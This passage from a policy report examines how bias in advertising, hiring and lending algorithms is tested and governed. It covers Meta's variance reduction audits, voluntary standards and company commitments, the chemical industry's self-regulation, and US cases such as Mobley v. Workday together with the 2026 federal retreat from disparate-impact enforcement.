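| Race, at most 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta proposed and pays the reviewer, Guidehouse, though the Justice Department had to consent to the choice. Guidehouse tested Meta's calculations on invented data, then applied the agreed formula to totals that Meta supplied. Its figures matched Meta's exactly, which rules out an arithmetic error but not a wrong count in the totals.

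These reports also lack a control group, because VRS applies to all housing advertisements. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a two-week trial by Meta that had one. The share of advertisements outside the 10% limit was 76% lower for sex and 54% lower for race than among advertisements delivered the old way.

Imana, Shen and colleagues later tested VRS independently by buying 36 pairs of identical advertisements, as reported in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025). The advertisements covered subjects such as golf, hair products and college courses, and each ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget. The researchers switched VRS on for one advertisement in each pair by declaring it a housing advertisement. In the 18 pairs that measured race, variance was always above 10% without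 VRS and below 10% with it. There was less variance by sex to correct, since it was already below 5% without VRS in 15 of 18 pairs.

The researchers could not see Meta's data on the eligible audience, so they estimated its make-up by averaging the audiences of advertisements that ran with the Variance Reduction System (VRS). This method was bound to make those advertisements look close to the eligible audience. But the raw figures also fell sharply for a hair-product advertisement, from 60–65% Black viewers without VRS to 43–44% with it.

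With VRS, an advertisement reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the advertiser paid 12% more to reach each thousand people. In four of six tests of the hair-product advertisement, fewer people in both of the compared groups saw it. Imana and colleagues then tried the simpler method of splitting the budget equally among four separate campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. In the vast majority of tests, this reached more people in each group than VRS did for the same money. Housing advertisers cannot do this themselves because the settlement bars them from targeting by race or sex, but Meta could do it for them. The higher cost therefore came from Meta's design and was not necessary for fairness.

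The settlement's measure also has gaps. It counts showings rather than people, so an advertisement that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times has zero variance. It also counts every advertisement above the minimum size equally. In a sample of about 33,000 political advertisements, exempting the largest 19% would have exempted 79% of all showings. The targets would allow Meta to exploit this, though Imana and colleagues do not claim that it does. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, notes that VRS covers only race and sex, leaving out disability, national origin and combinations such as Black women.

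Publicity and research exposed the problem, but binding targets came only after a lawsuit. Meta also voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit advertisements, where it had no legal targets. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product advertisement as a job or credit offer, Black users still made up 55–60% of its viewers, not far below the figure without VRS. This suggests the legal targets made a difference, although the comparison rests on one advertisement shown to three audiences.

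Nobody has shown whether the change helped people find homes. That would require following users to see who enquired about a home and who got it. The agreement provided for court oversight and outside review only until 27 June 2026. After that, checks may depend on outsiders, who can repeat the paired tests with an ordinary advertiser's account.

### Whether a duty to test has reduced discrimination

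Meta's results are weak evidence of what a testing mandate would achieve, because the settlement bound one company after a lawsuit, while a mandate also covers firms that nobody has accused. Black and colleagues note that research on New York City's hiring-audit law has largely examined whether employers comply and how good their audits are. No study so far seems to have measured the law's effect on discrimination by comparing how applicants fared with and without it.

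In such a study, researchers would need to measure the outcome without relying on the audits, as the engineers in Gujarat did when they re-checked the chimneys. In hiring, researchers could send matched applications under different names to employers inside and outside the area a law covers, before and after it takes effect. If the gap in replies between the names shrank more where employers had to test, the mandate would be a plausible cause. If audit scores improved but the gap did not shrink, employers may have learned to pass the test without treating applicants any better.

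## Self-governance by companies

Where no law requires a bias test, a company decides whether to run one, what to measure and what to do about the result. The six parts of a complete voluntary programme are principles, an internal review, a bias test, a decision on release, monitoring and publication. The developer of the call-centre tool could carry out all six, and any of them could fail.

The principle might be a promise that the company's products will treat all groups fairly. It has no effect until somebody turns it into something testable, such as whether the tool recommends women at least 90% as often as men for each job. The internal review should come before the engineers train the model. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2026, first published in 2019) proposes a written "human impact statement" for this stage. The developer would list the groups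 the tool could affect, estimate how its errors would affect each one, look for less discriminatory alternatives, and explain its choice of design. Careful reviewers of the call-centre tool would question the plan to predict who stays for two years.

Staff then run the bias test, and somebody decides whether to release the tool. Suppose the impact ratio for women is 0.73 and the sales team has promised delivery by Monday. If the head of sales makes the decision, the test result may not affect it. Katyal therefore recommends separating the people who build a system from those responsible for its compliance. After release, the developer needs applicant records from the employers that use the tool, so its contracts must give it access to them. Finally, the company publishes its results, but this is worthless if it publishes only the flattering ones.

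### What the standards require

A company can base such a programme on the AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework as voluntary guidance for identifying, assessing and reducing risks. The framework divides the work into four functions. "Govern" means assigning responsibility, "map" means working out whom a system could affect, "measure" means testing it, and "manage" means acting on the results. Under "measure", an organisation should evaluate fairness and bias and document what it finds.

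The 2023 framework sets no maximum gap between groups. A company could follow every step, record an impact ratio of 0.6, decide the risk is acceptable and release the tool.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard also dating from 2023, covers an organisation's "AI management system", the policies, responsibilities and checks that govern its use of AI. The organisation has to assess how its systems could affect individuals and groups, which should lead it to consider discrimination. Unlike the NIST framework, the standard offers certification by an outside body, which first examines the management system.

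That certificate is evidence that the developer has a working procedure for finding and handling risks such as bias. It is not a bias audit of any particular product, though an employer can easily mistake it for one. The employer still needs the tool's impact ratios for its own applicants.

### What AI developers publish

When developers release a general-purpose AI model, they often publish a "model card" or "system card" that describes how they tested it. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued at release and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. Developers' reporting on social impact was sparse and often superficial, and their reporting on bias was declining. Outside researchers covered bias more broadly and rigorously.

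Only the developer can disclose some facts, such as where the training data came from. In interviews, Reuel and colleagues found that developers gave such disclosures low priority unless the disclosures helped to sell the product or comply with rules. A developer may have run a test without publishing the result, but customers cannot use an unpublished result.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is a recent example. Its section on bias and integrity contains three evaluations: political even-handedness, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, and election integrity. The benchmark consists of short stories with questions about the people in them. A story might mention an older man and a younger man in a phone shop and ask which of them struggles with technology. If the story does not say, the right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that picks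 the older man is relying on a stereotype. Anthropic reports that the new models generally perform about as well on bias and integrity as its earlier ones.

None of the three evaluations tests how the model treats matching applicants for a job or a loan. Good results on short puzzles may reveal little about that, just as Karvonen and Marks's short hiring prompts did not reveal the bias that appeared with more realistic ones. A developer can fairly say that it does not know how every customer will use a general-purpose model. In that case, the employer has to run the test, and the system card cannot replace it.

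Anthropic has published more detail on political bias. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the company tested six models with thousands of prompts to see whether they treated opposing viewpoints with equal depth and engagement. One of its own models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded the answers, which is a conflict of interest, so the company also had OpenAI's GPT-5 grade the answers to a sample of 250 prompts. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders differed most on Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

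Publishing this disagreement lets readers judge the method, and no law required it. But political opinion is not a protected characteristic in US employment law. Even a thorough voluntary test may therefore cover what matters to the company and its critics but omit the discrimination that an applicant could sue over.

### The case for self-governance

A company usually knows more about its system than anyone else, and outsiders find it very hard to detect discrimination by software. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, gives the example of a bank that automatically refuses loans on its website. A rejected customer cannot see whether the bank refuses a disproportionate share of women. The bank may not know either, but it can find out from its own records.

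A developer can also act before anyone has applied. It can replace a badly chosen prediction target, as the maker of the hospital software began to do, while an outside critic could only recommend the change.

Companies can also move faster than legislators. If researchers discover that the languages listed on a CV reveal an applicant's ethnicity, a developer can test for this the following week, while a city council may need years to amend its audit rules. Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures let companies try different methods, aim at more than avoiding legal risk, and use one procedure in several countries. A company can also test more than a rule requires. A New York employer, for example, is free to add age and disability to its audit.

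Finally, a company has a reputation and customers to protect. An employer that fears a lawsuit has good reason to prefer a vendor with convincing test results. The companies named in *Gender Shades* improved their software and Amazon abandoned its CV-screening tool, both without a court order.

Katyal also makes a political argument for self-governance. When the article appeared, US legislators were showing little interest in regulating AI, so Katyal looked for remedies inside the industry, such as codes of conduct, impact statements and whistleblower protection. New York City and the European Union have since adopted AI rules, which weakens the argument there, but it still applies where legislators have done nothing.

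In his 2018 study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius welcomes voluntary principles but concludes that the protection of human rights "cannot be left to self-regulation". Katyal concedes that government intervention would be "much more effective". Both would prefer good regulation and differ mainly on how much to expect from companies without it.

The claim that companies hold the data is also only partly true. European data protection law restricts the use of data on race and health, so many organisations may not have the data that most methods of reducing bias depend on, as Zuiderveen Borgesius points out. US lenders face a similar limit on data about race, except in mortgage lending. Companies without this data still know their software better than outsiders do, but they lack a clear view of whom it disadvantages.

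### Whether companies keep their promises

A company can abandon a voluntary commitment at any time. Zuiderveen Borgesius calls this the main problem with self-regulation, and adds that the principles are often too abstract to give much guidance. For example, one group of researchers on fairness in machine learning calls on organisations, in its principles, to ensure that algorithmic decisions "do not create discriminatory or unjust impacts" across groups. A developer who wants to comply still has to choose between equal error rates and equal predictive value.

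Companies could solve both problems without a new law by promising a specific figure in their contracts with customers, such as an impact ratio of at least 0.9 for every job. pymetrics gave up some control by signing a contract that let its auditors publish whatever they found.

The largest recent set of promises by AI companies was much vaguer. In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined in 2024. Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence on each. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Four of the indicators show how bias fared:

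| Indicator | Companies that met it |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 of 16 |
| Report on societal risks such as fairness and bias | 7 of 16 |
| Deliberately try to provoke failures across a list of risks that includes bias | 2 of 16 |
| Empower the company's trust and safety team | 2 of 16 |

Every company described its model's capabilities, which also helps to sell the model. Fewer than half reported on societal risks, and even that figure overstates how many tested for bias. Amazon met the indicator by describing tests for hate speech, political misinformation and extremism, none of which measures whether a model treats groups unequally. The third indicator understates bias testing. Amazon said it had tested its models for unfairness but failed the indicator because it had not covered other risks on the list, such as a model copying itself.

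The seventh commitment mentions "avoiding harmful bias and discrimination" in its title, but its text lists safety teams, safety research, privacy and the protection of children, with no separate duty on bias. As a result, Adobe got no credit for its fairness research, which Wang and colleagues did not count as safety research. The commitments also applied only to new generative models more powerful than existing ones, so they did not cover a typical tool for ranking job applicants.

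A low score does not prove that a company broke its commitments. Most of them did not require companies to publish anything, so a company may have done the work in private. The two researchers who scored the companies also disagreed at first on about a quarter of their judgements, largely because the commitments were vague. A high score does not show that the commitments worked, since the company may have planned the same tests anyway. Customers have little reason to rely on a promise that outsiders cannot check, even if the company keeps it.

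### How many companies test, and who can overrule the testers

Surveys give only a rough idea of how many companies test without a legal duty. In *Diversity and Inclusion in AI* (2025), a survey of people who work with AI, 41% said their organisation audited its data for bias. Only 15% reported more advanced techniques, such as changing a detail in the input to see whether the output changes, as a paired test does. Another 11% said their organisation did nothing about bias in its data or that they did not know, and 30% could not say how their organisation evaluated whether its AI systems were inclusive.

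The true figures may be lower. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), an interview study that recruited through LinkedIn and personal contacts, warns that its volunteers may care more about fairness than their colleagues do and may exaggerate how much they do about it. The same could be true of any survey on the subject. Banks are also a poor guide to voluntary behaviour, because regulators already examine their lending.

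Interviews help explain why testing is patchy. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) describes a gap between academic research and industry that leaves practitioners struggling to test for fairness. Participants in *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) reported a lack of systematic fairness testing and difficulty balancing ethics with business priorities. Zuiderveen Borgesius adds that computer scientists often have to make ethical choices alone and find the risks hard to explain to senior managers. Testers may therefore fail to persuade managers even when nobody has decided to ignore bias.

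Separating builders from compliance staff, as Katyal proposes, would help, but both groups would still answer to the same chief executive. This is partly why Katyal relies so heavily on whistleblowers, who can reveal what the company keeps secret. But whistleblowers take a serious personal risk, and they can report a bad test result only if the company ran the test.

### When testing creates legal risk

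A company that tests its system may produce evidence against itself. Suppose the call-centre developer finds an impact ratio of 0.73, releases the tool anyway and later faces a lawsuit. If the claimants obtain the test report, they can show that the company knew about the gap. If the company had never tested, the claimants would have had to calculate the ratio from applicant records. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against testing unless the managers are ready to act on the result.

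Acting on the result can also be risky in the United States. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven gave its firefighters a promotion exam, then refused to use the results because they would have had a disparate impact by race. The Supreme Court held that this refusal was disparate treatment of the white firefighters who might have won promotion. An employer may do this only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

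According to Katyal, Barocas and Selbst read this decision as allowing a developer to look for discriminatory effects while designing a test or model. Once an employer has begun hiring with the model, they say, it needs that strong basis in evidence before it may correct the model. On this reading, the law rewards early testing and discourages the monitoring that should follow.

This reading may be too pessimistic. New Haven threw out the results of an exam people had already taken, whereas an employer that changes its model for next year's applicants doesn't take away anything people have already earned. But the legal risk may be growing. If courts accept the Justice Department's June 2026 opinion on Title VII, employers will find it harder to justify a correction by pointing to likely disparate-impact liability.

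Avoiding tests is still a poor defence where disparate impact remains unlawful. A claimant does not have to prove that the company intended or knew about the harm, so a company that never tests can harm more people and still lose in court. The safest course is to test before release and fix the problems found. A legal safe harbour for companies that test could encourage more of them to do so, but companies cannot create one for themselves.

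### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The American chemical industry tried self-governance on a much larger scale, and researchers could measure the results. Public trust in the industry collapsed during the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. It had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them.

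The codes prescribed practices but set no targets. One of them called for an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress once a year. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by the time King and Lenox published *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* in 2000.

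King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants from about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the companies belonged to the programme, including many of the largest. Federal law required plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals, and the researchers weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release in a given year, and scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that level.

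Companies that joined polluted more than others of their size and type. They then improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, so the study is not strong evidence that the programme did harm. But no version of the analysis showed members improving faster.

The comparison with non-members was essential. The industry's total toxic releases, weighted in the same way, fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction. But members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members sped up. An AI company may likewise report a falling bias score when its competitors have made the same progress without a voluntary programme.

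King and Lenox attribute the result to opportunism. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) divides the problem into three parts. Poor performers have the most to gain from joining (adverse selection), members can neglect the work once they have joined (moral hazard), and everybody benefits from the industry's better reputation whether or not they contributed (free riding). Each could affect a voluntary code for AI. The developer with the most biased tool may be the most eager to sign, and its customers would struggle to distinguish it from a developer that tests properly.

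The study has limits. Members may have reported their pollution more honestly than non-members, which would make them look dirtier. Toxic releases were only one of the programme's concerns, and members may have done better on worker safety or emergency planning. The study also covers only a single case from another industry.

American nuclear power companies also police themselves through an industry body, and King and Lenox cite research that credits it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The difference may be that this body could turn to the federal nuclear regulator. It twice passed its assessments to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. King and Lenox conclude that self-governance may need penalties from "informed outsiders", such as a regulator or an independent certifier.

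The chemical industry later moved in this direction. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the research by noting that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included outside checks. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

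King and Lenox could evaluate this voluntary programme only because the law required both members and non-members to report their emissions. Most employers publish no comparable data on whom their hiring tools select, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether companies with voluntary programmes discriminate less than other companies.

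## Complaints, lawsuits and enforcement after harm

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records it would never publish. But to get those records, a rejected job applicant has to start a case with very little information, often without knowing whether software scored her.

In the United States, a rejected job applicant who suspects discrimination normally complains first to the EEOC, within 180 days of the rejection (300 days in most states). The agency may investigate, arrange a settlement or sue, and if it does not sue, the applicant can. Claims about algorithms tend to rest on disparate impact because it requires no proof of intent.

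### The three steps of a disparate-impact claim

The Supreme Court first accepted this kind of claim in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required applicants to have finished high school or to pass an intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with doing the job well, and both disproportionately kept out Black applicants. The lower courts had found that the company did not mean to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled that this was no defence. In 1991 Congress wrote the claim into Title VII. In its June 2026 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel sets out the claim's three steps and attacks the way the EEOC applies them.

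The applicant must first identify a particular employment practice and show that it causes a disparate impact. A racial or gender imbalance in the workforce is not enough. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), most of an Alaskan salmon cannery's production workers were non-white and most of its other staff were white, but the Supreme Court required the workers to show which hiring practice had caused this. A woman rejected by the call-centre tool would have to show that the ranking software disadvantaged women, rather than the job advertisement or the interviews. She would need the selection rates of men and women at each stage, which only the employer or the developer has. If she can show that the stages cannot be separated, Title VII lets her challenge the whole process as one practice, but she still needs the overall selection rates.

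The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can read the job advertisement, but she cannot see any study of whether the scores predict performance. This is less of a problem because the employer has to produce the evidence and loses if it has none. The call-centre employer could show that people with high scores stay longer, but it may need to ask the developer for that evidence because it bought the tool.

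Even if the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller impact. For software, an expert could compare the current model with an alternative, but only with the company's data. Without that data, the applicant can suggest that the tool should predict sales instead of length of service, but she cannot show how well that would work.

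Age claims fall under a separate law, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA), which gives employers an easier defense. An employer can defend a practice by showing that it was based on a reasonable factor other than age, and does not have to adopt a better alternative.

EU law shifts more of the burden to the employer. Once an applicant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. The applicant still has to find those facts. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired somebody else. But if an employer refuses to disclose any information, a court may count that against the employer.

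### Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* is the main US test of how these rules apply to a developer. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its screening tools and was rejected every time. According to Fisher Phillips' *AI Workplace Screener Faces Bias Lawsuit*, he thinks the software could have inferred his race from the historically Black college he attended, his age from his graduation year, and his mental disabilities from personality tests.

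Four other applicants over 40 later joined him. The five say they submitted more than 3,000 applications between them and that some rejections came within minutes or in the middle of the night, according to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicant Seeks to Expand AI Workplace Screener Lawsuit*. Such timing suggests that a computer sent the rejection, but it doesn't show why the applicant was rejected. The software may have scored the CV, or it may have applied an employer's rule that applicants need a certain licence.

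Mobley's record of rejections is also weaker evidence than it looks. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' figures of more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and more than 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance, only about one person in 2,700 would get no offers from 100 applications. But people who apply for 100 jobs are not average applicants, and some jobs attract far more candidates than others. A long run of rejections is a reason to examine the software, but it cannot show that the software was biased.

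#### Whether a developer can be liable

Workday argued that its customers make the hiring decisions. Title VII covers employers, employment agencies and the agents of employers. In January 2024 the court dismissed Mobley's first complaint because he had not shown that Workday was an employment agency. He then argued that Workday was an agent of employers, and the EEOC filed a brief supporting him. According to Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*, the court asked before the hearing whether anyone would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold a service that screened out every graduate of historically Black colleges.

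On 12 July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the agent theory to proceed. According to the law firm Proskauer, she reasoned that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to Workday their traditional function of rejecting candidates or moving them forward. Workday would not be liable for merely applying an employer's own criteria, as a spreadsheet does when an employer uses it to sort applicants by age. Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims but let the disparate impact claims continue.

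Without the agent theory, applicants would have to sue each employer separately, in hundreds of cases about the same software, each with a small part of the data.

#### The age collective

On 16 May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective action on the age claim, in which people with similar claims can opt in to sue together. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and whom its AI did not recommend. One feature, Candidate Skills Match, rates how well an application matches the job posting as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin left the two sides to work out which of these ratings count as a recommendation.

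Workday objected that employers use its features differently and that applicants have different qualifications. Lin replied that whether the system disadvantages people over 40 is a question common to all the applicants, even if the effect varies between employers. She also held that applicants who want the court to stop the practice must show that they had to compete on unequal terms and mean to apply again, but not that they would have got the job. A claim for damages may require more.

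The applicants had to meet only a low standard at this stage, close to showing that their claim was plausible. The only direct result was that others would receive notice of the case. Workday had warned that this could mean inviting hundreds of millions of people, and more than 15,000 have joined.

#### The rulings of 2026

The applicants won most of the legal arguments in 2026. On 6 March, Lin ruled that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the ADEA (HR Dive, 2026). Two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country have held the opposite, so the age claim could still fail on appeal. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that Lin later refused to let Workday appeal on this point before the case ends.

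On 22 June Lin allowed claims under California's civil rights law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood note in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that this could expose a developer based in the state to such claims even when the applicant lives elsewhere. Lin also let one plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma, argue that the tools treat medical leave and similar gaps as signs of illness. She struck out another plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans, and a theory that Workday was liable as an employer for its own hiring, because the plaintiffs had added them without permission.

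The applicants had much less success obtaining evidence. On 29 May, a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. Workday had published a fact sheet saying that it tests for bias, but the magistrate judge held that mentioning the tests did not waive the privilege. A company can therefore advertise its testing while keeping the results from the people who say it harmed them. The ruling makes it safer for companies to test, but it also gives them a reason to treat a bias test as legal advice rather than as something engineers and customers should see.

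The magistrate judge also declined to order Workday to produce its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no right to obtain the data on demand. Some of those customers had told the applicants' lawyers to ask Workday instead. Workday did have to produce demographic reports on its own workforce, since it uses the same tools to hire.

#### The position now

On 14 September 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class action, which would let them represent a much larger group without each person having to opt in. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday made two filings on 10 November, one opposing the class action and the other asking Lin to break up the age collective.

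Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. In 2025 Lin had expected that graduation years could often stand in for age. If Workday's account is right, the plaintiffs still lack the information for a basic comparison of older and younger applicants.

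Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. If the software were the main obstacle, the plaintiffs should have done better where the feature was off. But applicants who rarely succeed anywhere can show little difference even if the feature hurts their chances. A stronger test would compare older and younger applicants for similar jobs before and after an employer switched a feature on, which requires the employers' records.

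Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, four years after Mobley sued. She has decided which claims may continue, but no court has ruled on whether Workday's tools discriminate. Workday denies that they do and says its AI is not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. That does not rule out disparate impact, because the tools may still use proxies for those traits.

### Settlements, and a different kind of claim

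Other cases have ended in settlements, which can bring money and changes without establishing whether the company broke the law. In 2023, iTutorGroup, which hired online English tutors, agreed to pay $365,000 to settle an EEOC lawsuit. The agency alleged that the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An applicant had noticed a difference in treatment after applying again with a later date of birth and getting an interview. This was a paired test with a single pair, which was enough because the alleged rule rejected everyone at or above the age cutoff. A single pair would rarely expose a model that only slightly lowers older people's scores.

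SafeRent scores prospective tenants for landlords. Two Black women who used housing vouchers brought a class action in Massachusetts in 2022, alleging that the scores disadvantaged Black and Hispanic voucher holders. The women said the scores relied on credit history and debts unrelated to rent, and ignored that the voucher would cover much of the rent. The court let their housing discrimination claim proceed although SafeRent was not the landlord. In 2024 SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million, without admitting wrongdoing. For five years it may not score applicants with vouchers unless an independent organisation has validated the score.

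A public authority can also act before a victim works out what happened. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general settled with Earnest, a student lender, for $2.5 million. The attorney general alleged that Earnest's model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants, and that the company had failed to test its models for disparate impact. Earnest denied the allegations but agreed to adopt written rules for its use of AI, test its models and report to the attorney general. As with Meta, enforcement after the event led to a duty to test, but only for the company investigated.

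A pending suit against Eightfold AI addresses the information problem directly. Eightfold ranks applicants by their "likelihood of success", and the plaintiffs allege that it compiled reports on them from unverified outside sources without their knowledge or consent. They are suing under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 US law that covers background reports as well as credit reports. Where the law applies, an employer must get a person's permission before obtaining a report and provide a copy before rejecting them because of it, and the person can dispute errors. The plaintiffs do not have to show a gap between groups. If courts accept that an AI ranking is such a report, rejected applicants would learn that software had assessed them and see some of the information it used, but they would still not know how it treated everyone else.

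### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. The EEOC had supported Mobley the year before, citing its own guidance on AI and adverse impact. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the agency later deleted that guidance. A similar change to federal credit rules affects lenders.

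The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of 9 June 2026 gives the constitutional argument for this policy. The office reasons that almost every hiring practice affects some group more than another, so an employer that could be liable for any such gap has a strong incentive to watch the racial make-up of its results and adjust its decisions accordingly. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, and the office argues that the government therefore may not pressure employers into doing so. The office's main example is New Haven's decision to discard its firefighters' exam results.

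The office does not conclude that Title VII's disparate-impact provisions must disappear. It proposes to treat a gap as evidence that may reveal hidden intentional discrimination, with three limits on when an employer can be liable:

- **Business necessity:** The employer need only show that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. Common selection methods such as aptitude tests count as job-related unless they have no plausible connection with the job.
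- **Causation:** The claimant must allege specific facts in the complaint to show that the practice itself caused the gap, and prove this later.
- **Alternatives:** The claimant must prove that an available alternative would have less impact and work just as well, including on cost. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer's judgement prevails.

For algorithms, the limit on causation could matter most. An applicant would need specific facts about the software before she could obtain the company's records. The looser test of business necessity would also protect tools that nobody has validated, because a developer can nearly always give a plausible reason for predicting what the tool predicts. The last limit changes less, since Title VII already requires claimants to show an equally effective alternative. A claimant with full access might meet that requirement more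 easily for software than for an interview, by producing a model with the same accuracy and a smaller gap between groups.

The opinion also creates a problem for companies that look for such a model, because it treats even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if the purpose is to alter the racial balance. A developer who switches from predicting cost to predicting illness can argue that illness is a better measure of need. The defense is weaker for a developer who compares 500 equally accurate models and picks the one with the smallest racial gap, although a claimant could sue if the developer failed to adopt that model.

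### The reply to the opinion

Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, disputes the claim that the law pushes employers to favour some groups. Burrows (2026) stresses in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the law forbids only unjustified impact and protects workers of every race and both sexes. An employer may keep a test that measures what the job requires if there is no less discriminatory alternative. Her example is a trucking company that settled with the EEOC in 2021 after a test led it to reject women for driving jobs. The company had no evidence that the test related to the job, and many of the women had already done such work successfully. An employer can fix a problem like this by using a better test, without giving preference to women.

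The two sides disagree partly about how employers behave. An employer faced with a gap might replace a bad test, or it might quietly adjust its decisions until the numbers look right. The office cites New Haven as an example of the second response. The Supreme Court ruled against the city, so the law already penalises that response, but the office answers that the city's choice shows the pressure to adjust was real. New Haven and Burrows's trucking company are single examples, so they don't show how common either response is.

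They also read the Supreme Court's decisions differently. The office relies on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 voting rights case in which the Court limited liability to circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. Burrows objects that *Callais* concerned the deliberate use of race to draw an electoral district, while Title VII's employment rules are race-neutral. A 2015 housing case is a better precedent for the office, because the Court warned that imposing liability for a statistical gap alone would raise serious constitutional questions. But the Court upheld disparate-impact claims in that case, and Title VII already lets an employer avoid liability for a gap by justifying it.

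*Griggs* is the hardest decision for the office to explain, because the Supreme Court imposed liability despite a finding that the company had no discriminatory intent. The office replies that there was at least a serious risk of such intent, because the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. This is a fair point about the facts, but the Court said it imposed liability because Congress had aimed the law at the consequences of employment practices, not only at motives. The office is therefore asking for a substantial change in the law, which only the Supreme Court or Congress can make binding on everyone.

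Federal agencies normally follow the office's opinions, so the EEOC is unlikely to bring disparate-impact cases while this one stands. Courts do not have to follow it. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports lawyers' advice that the opinion cannot protect employers from private lawsuits or state enforcement. In *Mobley*, Workday could cite the opinion against the race and sex claims under Title VII. But the opinion expressly does not cover the ADEA, and the California claims rest on state law.

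The practical loss may still be large, because the EEOC can investigate an employer and demand records before anyone sues, while a private claimant has to get a case past a motion to dismiss before demanding them. State authorities can do some of the same work, as Massachusetts did with Earnest, but only where state law and budgets allow it.

### What lawsuits achieve and what they miss

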